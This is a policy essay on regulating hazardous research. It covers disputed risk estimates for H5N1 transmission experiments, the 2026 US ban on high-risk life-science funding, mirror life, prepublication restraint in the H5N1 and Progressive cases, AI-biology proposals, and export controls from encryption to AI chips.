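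The table breaks the gap between the two estimates into its parts. The objections come from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the probability by a factor of | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Only viral infections count. There were none, so "fewer than one" replaces four | 4 | Nobody has shown that virus laboratories have fewer accidents, and the bacteria laboratories' years are still in the total |
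| Risk depends on the number of workers: 10 here, about 34 in the average laboratory | 3.4 | Many people with approved access spend little time in the laboratory |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs make infection less likely | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
| Antiviral drugs prevent 80% of the rest | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure, and the drug has to work on an altered virus |
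| A vaccinated, treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Clinical studies suggest 5 to 8 at best |
| Quarantine cuts the worker's contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Again, someone has to notice |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could spread in people |

Multiplied together, the first five factors come to about 2,000 and the last three to 20,000, which gives the gap of 40 million.

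Most of the 33 billion years comes from three round numbers: 10 for equipment and training, 100 for reduced shedding and 100 for quarantine. Together they lower the estimated probability 100,000-fold, and without them the figure would be about 330,000 years. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knows exactly how well individual safety measures work, and called his choices conservative.

Fouchier also wrongly multiplied the safeguards as if they failed independently. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, even strict quarantine can cut the overall chance of spread by a factor of about ten at most, because it does nothing in the unnoticed cases. Nobody hands out antiviral drugs in those cases either, so counting both factors in full overstates the protection. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a real example of safeguards failing together. In three recent CDC accidents, staff believed dangerous material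 was harmless or uncontaminated and sent it out of high-containment laboratories, so even the best equipment there could not protect workers in the laboratories that received it.

Fouchier's starting figure of zero infections is weak evidence too. By a standard rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in some number of years could still have a true rate as high as three divided by that number. Here that is three infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, not much better than the four that Lipsitch and Inglesby started from. The possible rate for viruses alone would be higher, because fewer of those years would have been spent on them.

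Fouchier had some evidence that laboratory infections rarely spread. US laboratories reported 11 infections of all kinds between 2004 and 2010, and none passed to anyone else. But 11 cases are too few to rule out a 5% or even 20% chance of an infection spreading, and none of them involved a virus. Fouchier also noted that nobody had recorded a laboratory infection in a decade of flu transmission studies, and that natural flu pandemics arrive about every 30 years. A small added risk might be worth taking if the research helps to prevent one.

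Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that this last argument conflicted with the claim that ferret viruses are less dangerous to people. If a quarter of the viruses made in ferret experiments were dangerous to humans, they reasoned, the risk would be a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But health officials who used the results to decide which natural viruses to worry about would pick the wrong ones three times out of four. Buhnerkempe and colleagues later found, in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (2015), that spread in ferrets tracks spread in people fairly well across types of flu, though not well enough to classify a particular strain with confidence. Their finding supports some of the claimed benefit and some of the risk.

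The benefit of an experiment also depends on the alternatives. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) applies a test from the Nuremberg Code, which was written after the Second World War to govern experiments on people. Under this test, an experiment that endangers life must offer benefits that outweigh the danger and that safer methods cannot deliver. Much of the money spent on altered viruses could go to vaccines or surveillance instead.

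Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate for the sake of argument and still found the research too dangerous. If 30 laboratories each have a one in a million chance of an infection per year, the chance of at least one infection over ten years is 0.03%. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that an infection starts a pandemic and that the pandemic kills 140 million people, which gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory each year. Klotz remarked that no ethics board would approve a study of human subjects with that many expected deaths.

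Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, complained that Klotz had not justified the numbers scientifically. Their main disagreement was over the probability of spread, which Klotz put at 10% and Fouchier at 0.003% at most. Using Fouchier's figure reduces Klotz's estimate from 14 deaths a year to about 0.004, or one death every 240 years, a risk most people would probably accept.

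Lipsitch and Inglesby make the stronger case. Their range is very wide, and its upper end is surely too high for the most careful laboratories, but their estimate starts from actual accidents. They also conceded that an assessment should give some credit for Fouchier's precautions, and proposed that impartial assessors decide how much. Fouchier, who disclosed receiving funding for the research, was estimating the safety of his own laboratory.

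### From the commissioned assessment to the 2026 ban

The US government paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do the assessment that the pause was supposed to allow. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon's figures suggest a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research of this kind would cause a global pandemic. Klotz counted 15 laboratories under the NIH pause. For 15 laboratories, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would give a chance of 0.15% to 1.5% a year, and Fouchier's would give about one in two billion. The top of Gryphon's range is just below the critics' range, and the bottom is about 40,000 times Fouchier's figure.

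Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, but that judgment is harder to check. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a 2016 ethical analysis, notes that the risks of misuse are especially difficult to estimate because they depend on what malicious people decide to do, whereas accidents leave a record.

The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, after just over three years. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with a review of individual proposals before funding. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would do as well, which is close to Lipsitch and Galvani's test. They did not have to show that the chance of a pandemic was below a set threshold. By 2019 the department had cleared new H5N1 projects from Kawaoka and Fouchier, and critics complained that it kept the reviewers'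 names and reasoning secret.

The Covid-19 pandemic made the issue far more political, because some people suspected the virus came from a laboratory while others thought the evidence pointed to animals. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that made research institutions responsible for spotting risky projects across more pathogens. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, which took them more than 14 months.

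The result was the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition on such research. The policy bars federal funding for work likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. Projects that might have such an outcome go to a new independent review body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

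The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus, while the new policy applies to any biological agent. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a move from a list of pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. This avoids the weakness of lists, which omit whatever nobody has thought of, but it leaves much more to judgement. A project has "potential" for a banned outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. Even under the outright ban, according to a footnote, benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the possible harm.

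Lipsitch, who had argued for tighter control for over a decade, thought the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. There is some support for this worry. After the executive order, officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports warnings from infectious disease experts that the limits could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

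Those suspensions continue until the review body is operating and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026. The 2014 pause was to end after a study, but the new funding ban has no end date, although the White House must review the policy at least every four years.

Like most of its predecessors, the policy works through grants, so it does not stop a privately funded laboratory. The US government acknowledges that stopping one would take a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational work, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. The restriction begins when someone proposes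 to make the designed agent in a laboratory. This makes sense if building the agent is the hard part, but it offers no protection if someone who does not need a federal grant obtains the design.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror organism would have them all reversed. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

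CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes a warning against creating mirror life that 38 scientists published in the journal *Science* in December 2024. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them, so an escaped strain could spread widely and be impossible to recall. The group asked scientists not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for them, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. At least one member of the group had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

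This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, but Sunstein's objection to it has less force here because the losses from a ban look small. The clearest benefits come from mirror molecules, which chemists can make without making anything alive. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, says these molecules could lead to more effective medicines. No one yet has a laboratory, a company or a career that depends on mirror bacteria, and a ban will be much harder to agree on once people do.

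There is less evidence about the risk of mirror life than there was for gain-of-function research. Lipsitch and Inglesby could count laboratory infections, but mirror organisms do not exist, so there are no accidents to count. The most direct test of the forecast would be to build one, which is what the scientists want to prevent. However, researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, and these experiments have given the forecast some support and could give it more. A regulator defending a ban on mirror life would need to rely on such results, because the European judges in the antibiotics case refused to accept a "purely hypothetical" risk.

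Nearly everyone considers creating a mirror organism "a very, very bad idea", according to John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute. Scientists disagree more about what to do now. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some are pushing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that others oppose a ban at this stage and that no government had passed one into law. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to prohibit. A rule against only finished organisms may come too late, since most of the necessary methods would exist by then, but a rule against the methods would also stop some work on medicines.

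The July 2026 US policy draws the line at the organism. A footnote classes the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which denies it federal money. This early restriction sacrifices almost nothing at present, since mirror organisms may be decades away. It does not bind private funders or other countries, which would need their own rules and a way to check that laboratories follow them. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November on research that may make mirror life detectable.

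## Review before publication: the H5N1 papers and the Progressive case

Funding rules like the July 2026 policy apply before an experiment starts. Once scientists have written up the results, the US government can restrict only the paper. It has rarely tried to, and American law makes restricting a paper much harder than regulating a product.

A prior restraint is an order that stops publication in advance. Courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards, partly because the public can't judge a censor's decision without seeing what the censor removed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the US Supreme Court said prior restraints could be allowed in very few cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it applied a heavy presumption against prior restraints and let two newspapers go on printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history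 of the Vietnam War. That presumption does not apply to product regulations such as limits on lead in petrol.

Publication also can't be undone. When the EPA restricted lead in petrol, American fuel companies had been adding it for 50 years, and the rule still helped because it cut the lead in petrol people had yet to burn. But nobody can take a method back from the people who have read it, so officials have a strong reason to act before publication. For the same reason, a ban achieves very little once someone else has published the same information.

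### The two bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 Fouchier's paper on airborne H5N1 was under review at *Science* and Kawaoka's at *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, how someone might misuse the results and whether the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The board could only advise. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal authority over the papers.

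In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members explained why in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that the details would help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus as a weapon. They admitted the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and abilities of anyone seeking to do harm, and they gave no probability. But they judged the potential harm to be unusually large and greater than the benefits of full publication.

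The size of that harm was in dispute. Board members cited a death rate of 59% among people known to have caught H5N1. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought this too high, because it counted only people ill enough to go to hospital. Board member Michael Osterholm and a co-author replied that studies of blood samples supported a rate of 30% to 80%.

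The recommendation also assumed that officials could find a way to send the missing details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, who read both the full and the shortened versions under tight security and concluded that nobody could set up such a system in time. Some also observed that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the missing details, since the methods were not new.

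The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It also had unpublished data on how the virus was spreading and evolving, and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term, partly because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the papers' data could improve surveillance, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating.

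A minority disagreed, and thought that Fouchier's altered viruses did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the natural strain. All 18 voting members supported full publication of the paper by Kawaoka, who used less virulent strains, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The government accepted the advice in April, and the papers appeared in May and June, while the pause on the experiments continued.

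### Better evidence or a different standard?

One reading of the reversal is that the board corrected its forecast when it learned more. The researchers had clarified what their viruses could do, and the field data made the benefits of publication look larger. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not all in the same strain. If the combination might arise naturally, the people watching for it need to know which mutations to look for.

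The other reading is that the board had no stable standard. In January its members described weighing harm against benefit. By March the board was saying it supported unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create "a significant and near-term risk", or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. The March standard makes it much harder to justify withholding anything. The board also acknowledged that no specific guidelines existed for analysing flu experiments of this kind.

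Osterholm, who was in the minority, accused the NIH of planning a biased agenda and called the security briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" of its kind. He also complained that no disinterested expert had assessed whether people with limited skills could repeat the experiments. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, reported the agency's reply in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). The NIH said that the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its earlier decision, and that many members had found the briefing thorough.

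The vote on Kawaoka's paper supports the second reading. The minority considered that paper safer because it used less virulent strains, but the board almost certainly knew this before March, since the experiment used a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. Yet in December every member had wanted the details withheld. By March, the WHO meeting had found no workable way to share the details selectively, so the board had to choose between publishing them for everyone and keeping them from health agencies too.

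The new evidence probably mattered more for Fouchier's paper, where the dispute was about how dangerous the virus was. But the board didn't estimate the chance of misuse in either December or March, so outsiders can't tell how much its forecast changed. Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause an outbreak. That is weak evidence against the December forecast, because a member could have thought misuse very unlikely and still voted to withhold the details.

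The board did agree that review should start before a manuscript is finished. A US policy issued the same week directed funding agencies to look for dual-use concerns in proposals and continuing projects. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* two years later that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials also wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law that let them do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to export controls, which governments had previously applied to encryption software. European rules required a licence to export certain technology that could help make biological weapons, and the officials treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as an export.

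Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence, which was punishable by up to six years in prison. He then applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus MC, went to court over the principle, because the European rules exempt basic research and the hospital's scientists believed their work qualified.

A court in Haarlem sided with the Dutch government in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court should never have taken the case. The appeal court did not decide whether a scientific paper needs an export licence, though the government considered itself vindicated. To get an answer, a scientist would apparently have to be refused a licence, or publish without one and risk prison.

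### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the US Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. Howard Morland, the freelancer who wrote it, had no access to classified documents and said the information was already public. He and the editors wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The department replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

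The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The government argued that the Act covers even facts from public sources if a writer combines them in a way that reveals something new and dangerous. On 26 March Judge Robert Warren barred The Progressive from publishing the disputed passages.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) at first predicted a fairly modest harm. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since it takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could "possibly" help a medium-sized country get one sooner by steering it away from dead ends. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test, and Warren took this to suggest that the ideas were harder to find than the magazine claimed. Hans Bethe, one of the country's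 leading physicists, had testified that the public literature did not contain the design.

Warren found that the article probably violated the Atomic Energy Act. He also held that it met a stricter test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires that publication cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, because a nuclear war could start without warning.

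The judge based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Ruling wrongly against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake.

This resembles the reasoning in the leaded petrol case, where a more serious harm justified acting on a smaller probability. But Warren never asked how small the probability was. For the article to cause a nuclear war, some country would have to want the bomb, the article would have to save it time, and the country would have to start or provoke a war that would not otherwise have happened. Warren had evidence for the second step but very little for the third. If the article brought one country's bomb forward by two years, the expected harm would be the added danger of those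 two years, which is far smaller than the annihilation he weighed against press freedom. His wording also became more confident without new evidence. He wrote in his opinion that publication could speed up a country's work, but in his formal findings he wrote that it "will" cause immediate and irreparable damage by doing so.

The defence also had some technical evidence. In an affidavit that the magazine later printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists wrote that the basic secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. Warren had considered appointing a panel of experts but decided against it, because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had. Before issuing the order, he offered to appoint five mediators, including two weapons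 scientists and two people from the media, but the two sides did not agree.

In September, newspapers printed a letter by another amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that described much of the same design. The government then abandoned the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told The Harvard Crimson that the restraint had cost $150,000 in legal fees.

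Critics see the case as proof that the secret could not be kept. Two amateurs had worked it out independently within a year, so a government with a weapons programme could presumably do the same. The lawsuit may even have helped such a government, because Warren wrote in his published findings that the article was more accurate than anything in the public literature. Knoll said the government should never have brought the case.

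Defenders reply that Morland's skill in choosing the right facts and guesses had some value to a foreign weapons programme, even if each fact was public. Like Warren, they also think delay is valuable in itself. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates, urged the magazine to consider the damage the article could do to efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. The federation preferred a settlement to a court ruling and warned that similar disputes would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

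India and North Korea have since said that they tested hydrogen bombs, but nobody has shown that the article helped either of them. The critics have the stronger argument about this article, since the restraint kept its contents secret for six months longer at most, but that doesn't show that every such secret is already out. No appeal court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it is a weak precedent.

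### Who judged, and whether restraint could work

| | Bird flu papers in the US | Fouchier's paper in the Netherlands | Hydrogen bomb article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the forecast | A board of outside experts with no power to enforce its advice | A government ministry with the power to refuse a licence | One federal judge, relying on rival experts' statements |
| Could the authors answer it? | Yes, in person and by revising the papers, but some of the evidence was classified | In a licence application, and in court only after publication | In court, but not fully in public |
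| Could restraint still work? | Probably not for long, because the methods were standard | No better than in the US, since it was the same paper | Only until someone else published |

The board gave authors the best chance to make their case. Fouchier and Kawaoka explained their results to people who understood the work, and changed some minds. *The Progressive* had lawyers and a hearing, but the court order also stopped its editors from discussing the article's specific contents. Knoll complained to MPR (1979), a Minnesota radio network, that the editors could not even confirm or deny what other people had published. This made it hard for them to show readers that the secret was already public, which was their main argument.

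The American board knew the most about the forecast but could not enforce its advice, while the Dutch ministry could threaten prison under a law that may not have covered the paper. None of these bodies could reliably find out how many other people already knew the information or could soon work it out. In all three cases, this question of marginal risk mattered at least as much as how dangerous the information was.

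### Proposals for AI and AI-assisted biology

The H5N1 review was possible because two journals were willing to delay publication. Biologists now often post papers first on preprint servers, which put them online with little checking. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could identify the preprints that need closer review. They used a keyword search to narrow about 52,700 papers posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 to 2,361. They then gave the titles and abstracts of the latest 1,000 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which flagged 232.

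At that rate, human reviewers would have to read about 550 papers from the two years, which seems manageable. But the flags are not yet reliable enough to justify holding up a paper. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times on 17 criteria, and its scores did not meet the usual standard for reliable agreement on any criterion. A second model's average score for the same papers was about a sixth as high. The software also did not process the methods sections, where the most sensitive details would be.

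Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, wants institutions and journals to review risky biology papers before submission, with criteria for when to remove the methods or delay their publication. Zhang puts these safeguards in the last stage of the plan, after at least three years of other work, and bases them mainly on evidence from neighbouring fields. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a named committee to decide which AI safety research is too hazardous to publish, a public log of its decisions and a second review by different people. The NSABB had no separate panel for second reviews in 2012, so the same board reviewed the H5N1 papers both times.

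Some researchers already do this voluntarily. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) omits some operational details, and the researchers sought advice from several university offices before releasing it.

Other proposals would restrict the data or the model instead of the paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts biological data into five levels by how much it could help an AI model design a dangerous pathogen. Most data would stay open, and scientists would need approval to use the most sensitive kinds. There is some evidence that this could work. Two biological models whose developers left out certain viral data did worse on tasks involving those viruses. The controls would cover only new data, since existing data is already public.

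Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal to a neutral body. Erasmus MC could challenge the Dutch licence rule in court, but the first ruling came more than a year after Fouchier's paper appeared. The board's rules would also bind private laboratories, which US funding policies do not cover. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises a concern about emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls during a significant outbreak, but scientists often need early data to recognise an outbreak in the first place.

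*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, from June 2026, would move the review even earlier, before anyone builds the model. Developers would need a review if they could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability or planned to train it on sensitive data. This follows the NSABB's advice to start early, but the review would have to rely on a forecast of what an unbuilt model will do.

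The most restrictive idea comes from *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which considers how governments could enforce an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. One of its 28 possible mechanisms is for inspectors to review certain AI research before publication, with the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. In the US, such review would probably meet the same constitutional objections as the order against *The Progressive*. It would also be hard to make effective. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Many other groups would have enough computing power to rediscover an idea like that.

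AI may make rediscovery easier. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems able to produce new knowledge quickly could spread dangerous information irreversibly, so science may have to give up unconditional openness. But that speed also weakens the case for permanent secrecy, because a capable system might soon reconstruct whatever a journal removes. A temporary delay is easier to defend, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* (July 2026) proposes holding back biological AI models for a limited period while defenders prepare. Companies that make DNA to order, for instance, could test whether a new model's designs get past their screening and fix the screening if they do.

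## Export controls on emerging technology, from encryption to AI chips

The Dutch government used export controls in an unusual way when it demanded that Fouchier get a licence for a scientific paper. Governments mostly use these controls to keep weapons, and dual-use goods that could help make or operate them, from adversaries. The US has gone furthest in applying export controls to computing, first to encryption software and since 2022 to the chips used to train and run AI models.

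### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a list of dual-use goods, software and technology. Each entry describes an item in technical terms, such as how fast a chip can calculate. The entry and the destination determine whether an exporter needs a licence, so a company may be free to ship a chip to Canada but need a licence for China. BIS also announces whether it will review applications case by case, which gives the applicant a real chance, or under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse them.

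If a company in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese engineer there who is not a permanent US resident, the law counts this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. But the engineer must receive the technology. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of it, nor is merely having potential access. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS also said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions.

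BIS can also restrict a single company without changing the public list, by sending it an "is-informed" letter notifying it that it now needs a licence for a given export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not publish these letters, uses them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and often follows them with a public rule. In August 2022, for example, BIS sent Nvidia and AMD letters about their best AI chips six weeks before it announced restrictions for everyone. In June 2026, Commerce used such a letter against two of Anthropic's models.

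The government can impose these controls without showing that an export has ever hurt anyone. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told BIS to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. BIS can send some is-informed letters if it finds an "unacceptable risk" that a foreign military-intelligence service will get the item. It does not have to show that the harm is more likely than not, or quantify the risk.

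Companies also have fewer ways to contest the forecast than the petrol and benzene companies had. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before it makes a rule, and from the general statute under which companies sue federal agencies for acting unreasonably. A company can still argue that BIS broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a judge has much less scope to examine whether the evidence supports the restriction. These exemptions make some sense, because the feared harm is a stronger enemy in a future war and much of the evidence is secret, but they mean that hardly anyone outside the government checks the forecast.

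### Encryption in the 1990s

In the early 1990s US officials warned that criminals, terrorists and foreign governments would use strong encryption to hide their messages from investigators and spies. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992 companies could fairly easily get permission to export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a fast computer to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 trillion trillion times as many.

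People outside American intelligence agencies could also break a 40-bit key. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, broke one in three and a half hours using about 250 university computers.

In 1991, Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a much stronger encryption program called PGP and gave it away to protect people's email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export. A reader in another country could scan the pages and run the program.

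Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and officials told him he would need a licence. He challenged the licensing system in court in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence was a prior restraint. A federal judge agreed. In May 1999 a panel of the appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to answer to a court. The panel did not decide whether the forecast about criminals and spies was right.

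The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but before it could, the Clinton administration changed the rules in January 2000 to let companies export encryption of any strength to most customers after a one-time review. A judge dismissed what remained of Bernstein's case in 2003. Like the case against *The Progressive*, the dispute ended without a binding ruling on the main question.

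The officials were right that criminals would come to use encryption that police could not break, but the problem took much longer to appear than they had suggested. US courts publish an annual count of wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. In 2000 there were 22, and police could read the messages in all of them. Police first reported failures in 2012, in four cases. By 2019 they were failing in hundreds of cases a year, since many phones and messaging apps by then encrypted messages automatically. The counts do not cover spying abroad, a main reason for controlling exports, and there is very little public evidence about that.

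The export rules probably could not have prevented any of this. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made outside the US by 1999. The rules did cause harm, some of which lasted long after 2000. In 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them. Relaxing the rules also had large benefits. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

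In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Most of its members had security clearances and had heard the classified arguments. They said that people could debate the policy reasonably without knowing those arguments, which weakened the government's claim that outsiders would agree with it if they knew the secrets.

### The search for "emerging and foundational" technologies

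In 2018 Congress tried to make this kind of forecasting routine. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), the new Act effectively required BIS to lead a regular process, with other agencies, for finding "emerging" and "foundational" technologies and adding them to the control list. The criteria are in section 4817 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*. A technology qualifies if it is essential to national security and is not already on certain lists of critical technologies. The agencies must consider:

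- how far other countries have developed the technology
- how controls might affect its development in the US
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad

The public must also be allowed to comment. An advisory committee must identify technologies likely to develop over the next five or ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4817*, a summary of the law. Once the agencies identify a technology, Commerce must control it, at a minimum by requiring a licence to export it to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

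These criteria are sensible. Under them, the fact that foreigners could already get strong encryption would have counted against restricting PGP. But the criteria make it hard to control a technology at an early stage, when nobody knows who will develop it or what it will be good for.

In November 2018 the Commerce Department published 14 broad categories of technologies it might control, including biotechnology, robotics, quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces and AI, and asked for comments. The AI category covered neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition and language processing. A licence requirement for everything in that category would have applied to email spam filters and much of university computer science.

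The controls that followed were far narrower. In January 2020 BIS restricted software that uses neural networks to pick out objects in satellite images. By October 2020 Commerce counted 37 new controls on emerging technologies, many of them on technical items that the US had agreed on with other countries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that Congress's US-China Economic and Security Review Commission criticised Commerce for asking the public what "emerging" and "foundational" technologies should cover and then taking no further action.

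Part of the trouble was that the responsible agencies lacked the technical staff to design effective controls, according to NSCAI (2021), a commission Congress set up to study AI and national security. The commission advised them to use export controls on AI sparingly and to target "discrete chokepoints". The most obvious chokepoint in AI was the advanced chip. Very few companies could make the best chips, production relied on American designs or equipment, and BIS could define the chips by measurable performance.

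### What BIS expected China to do with AI chips

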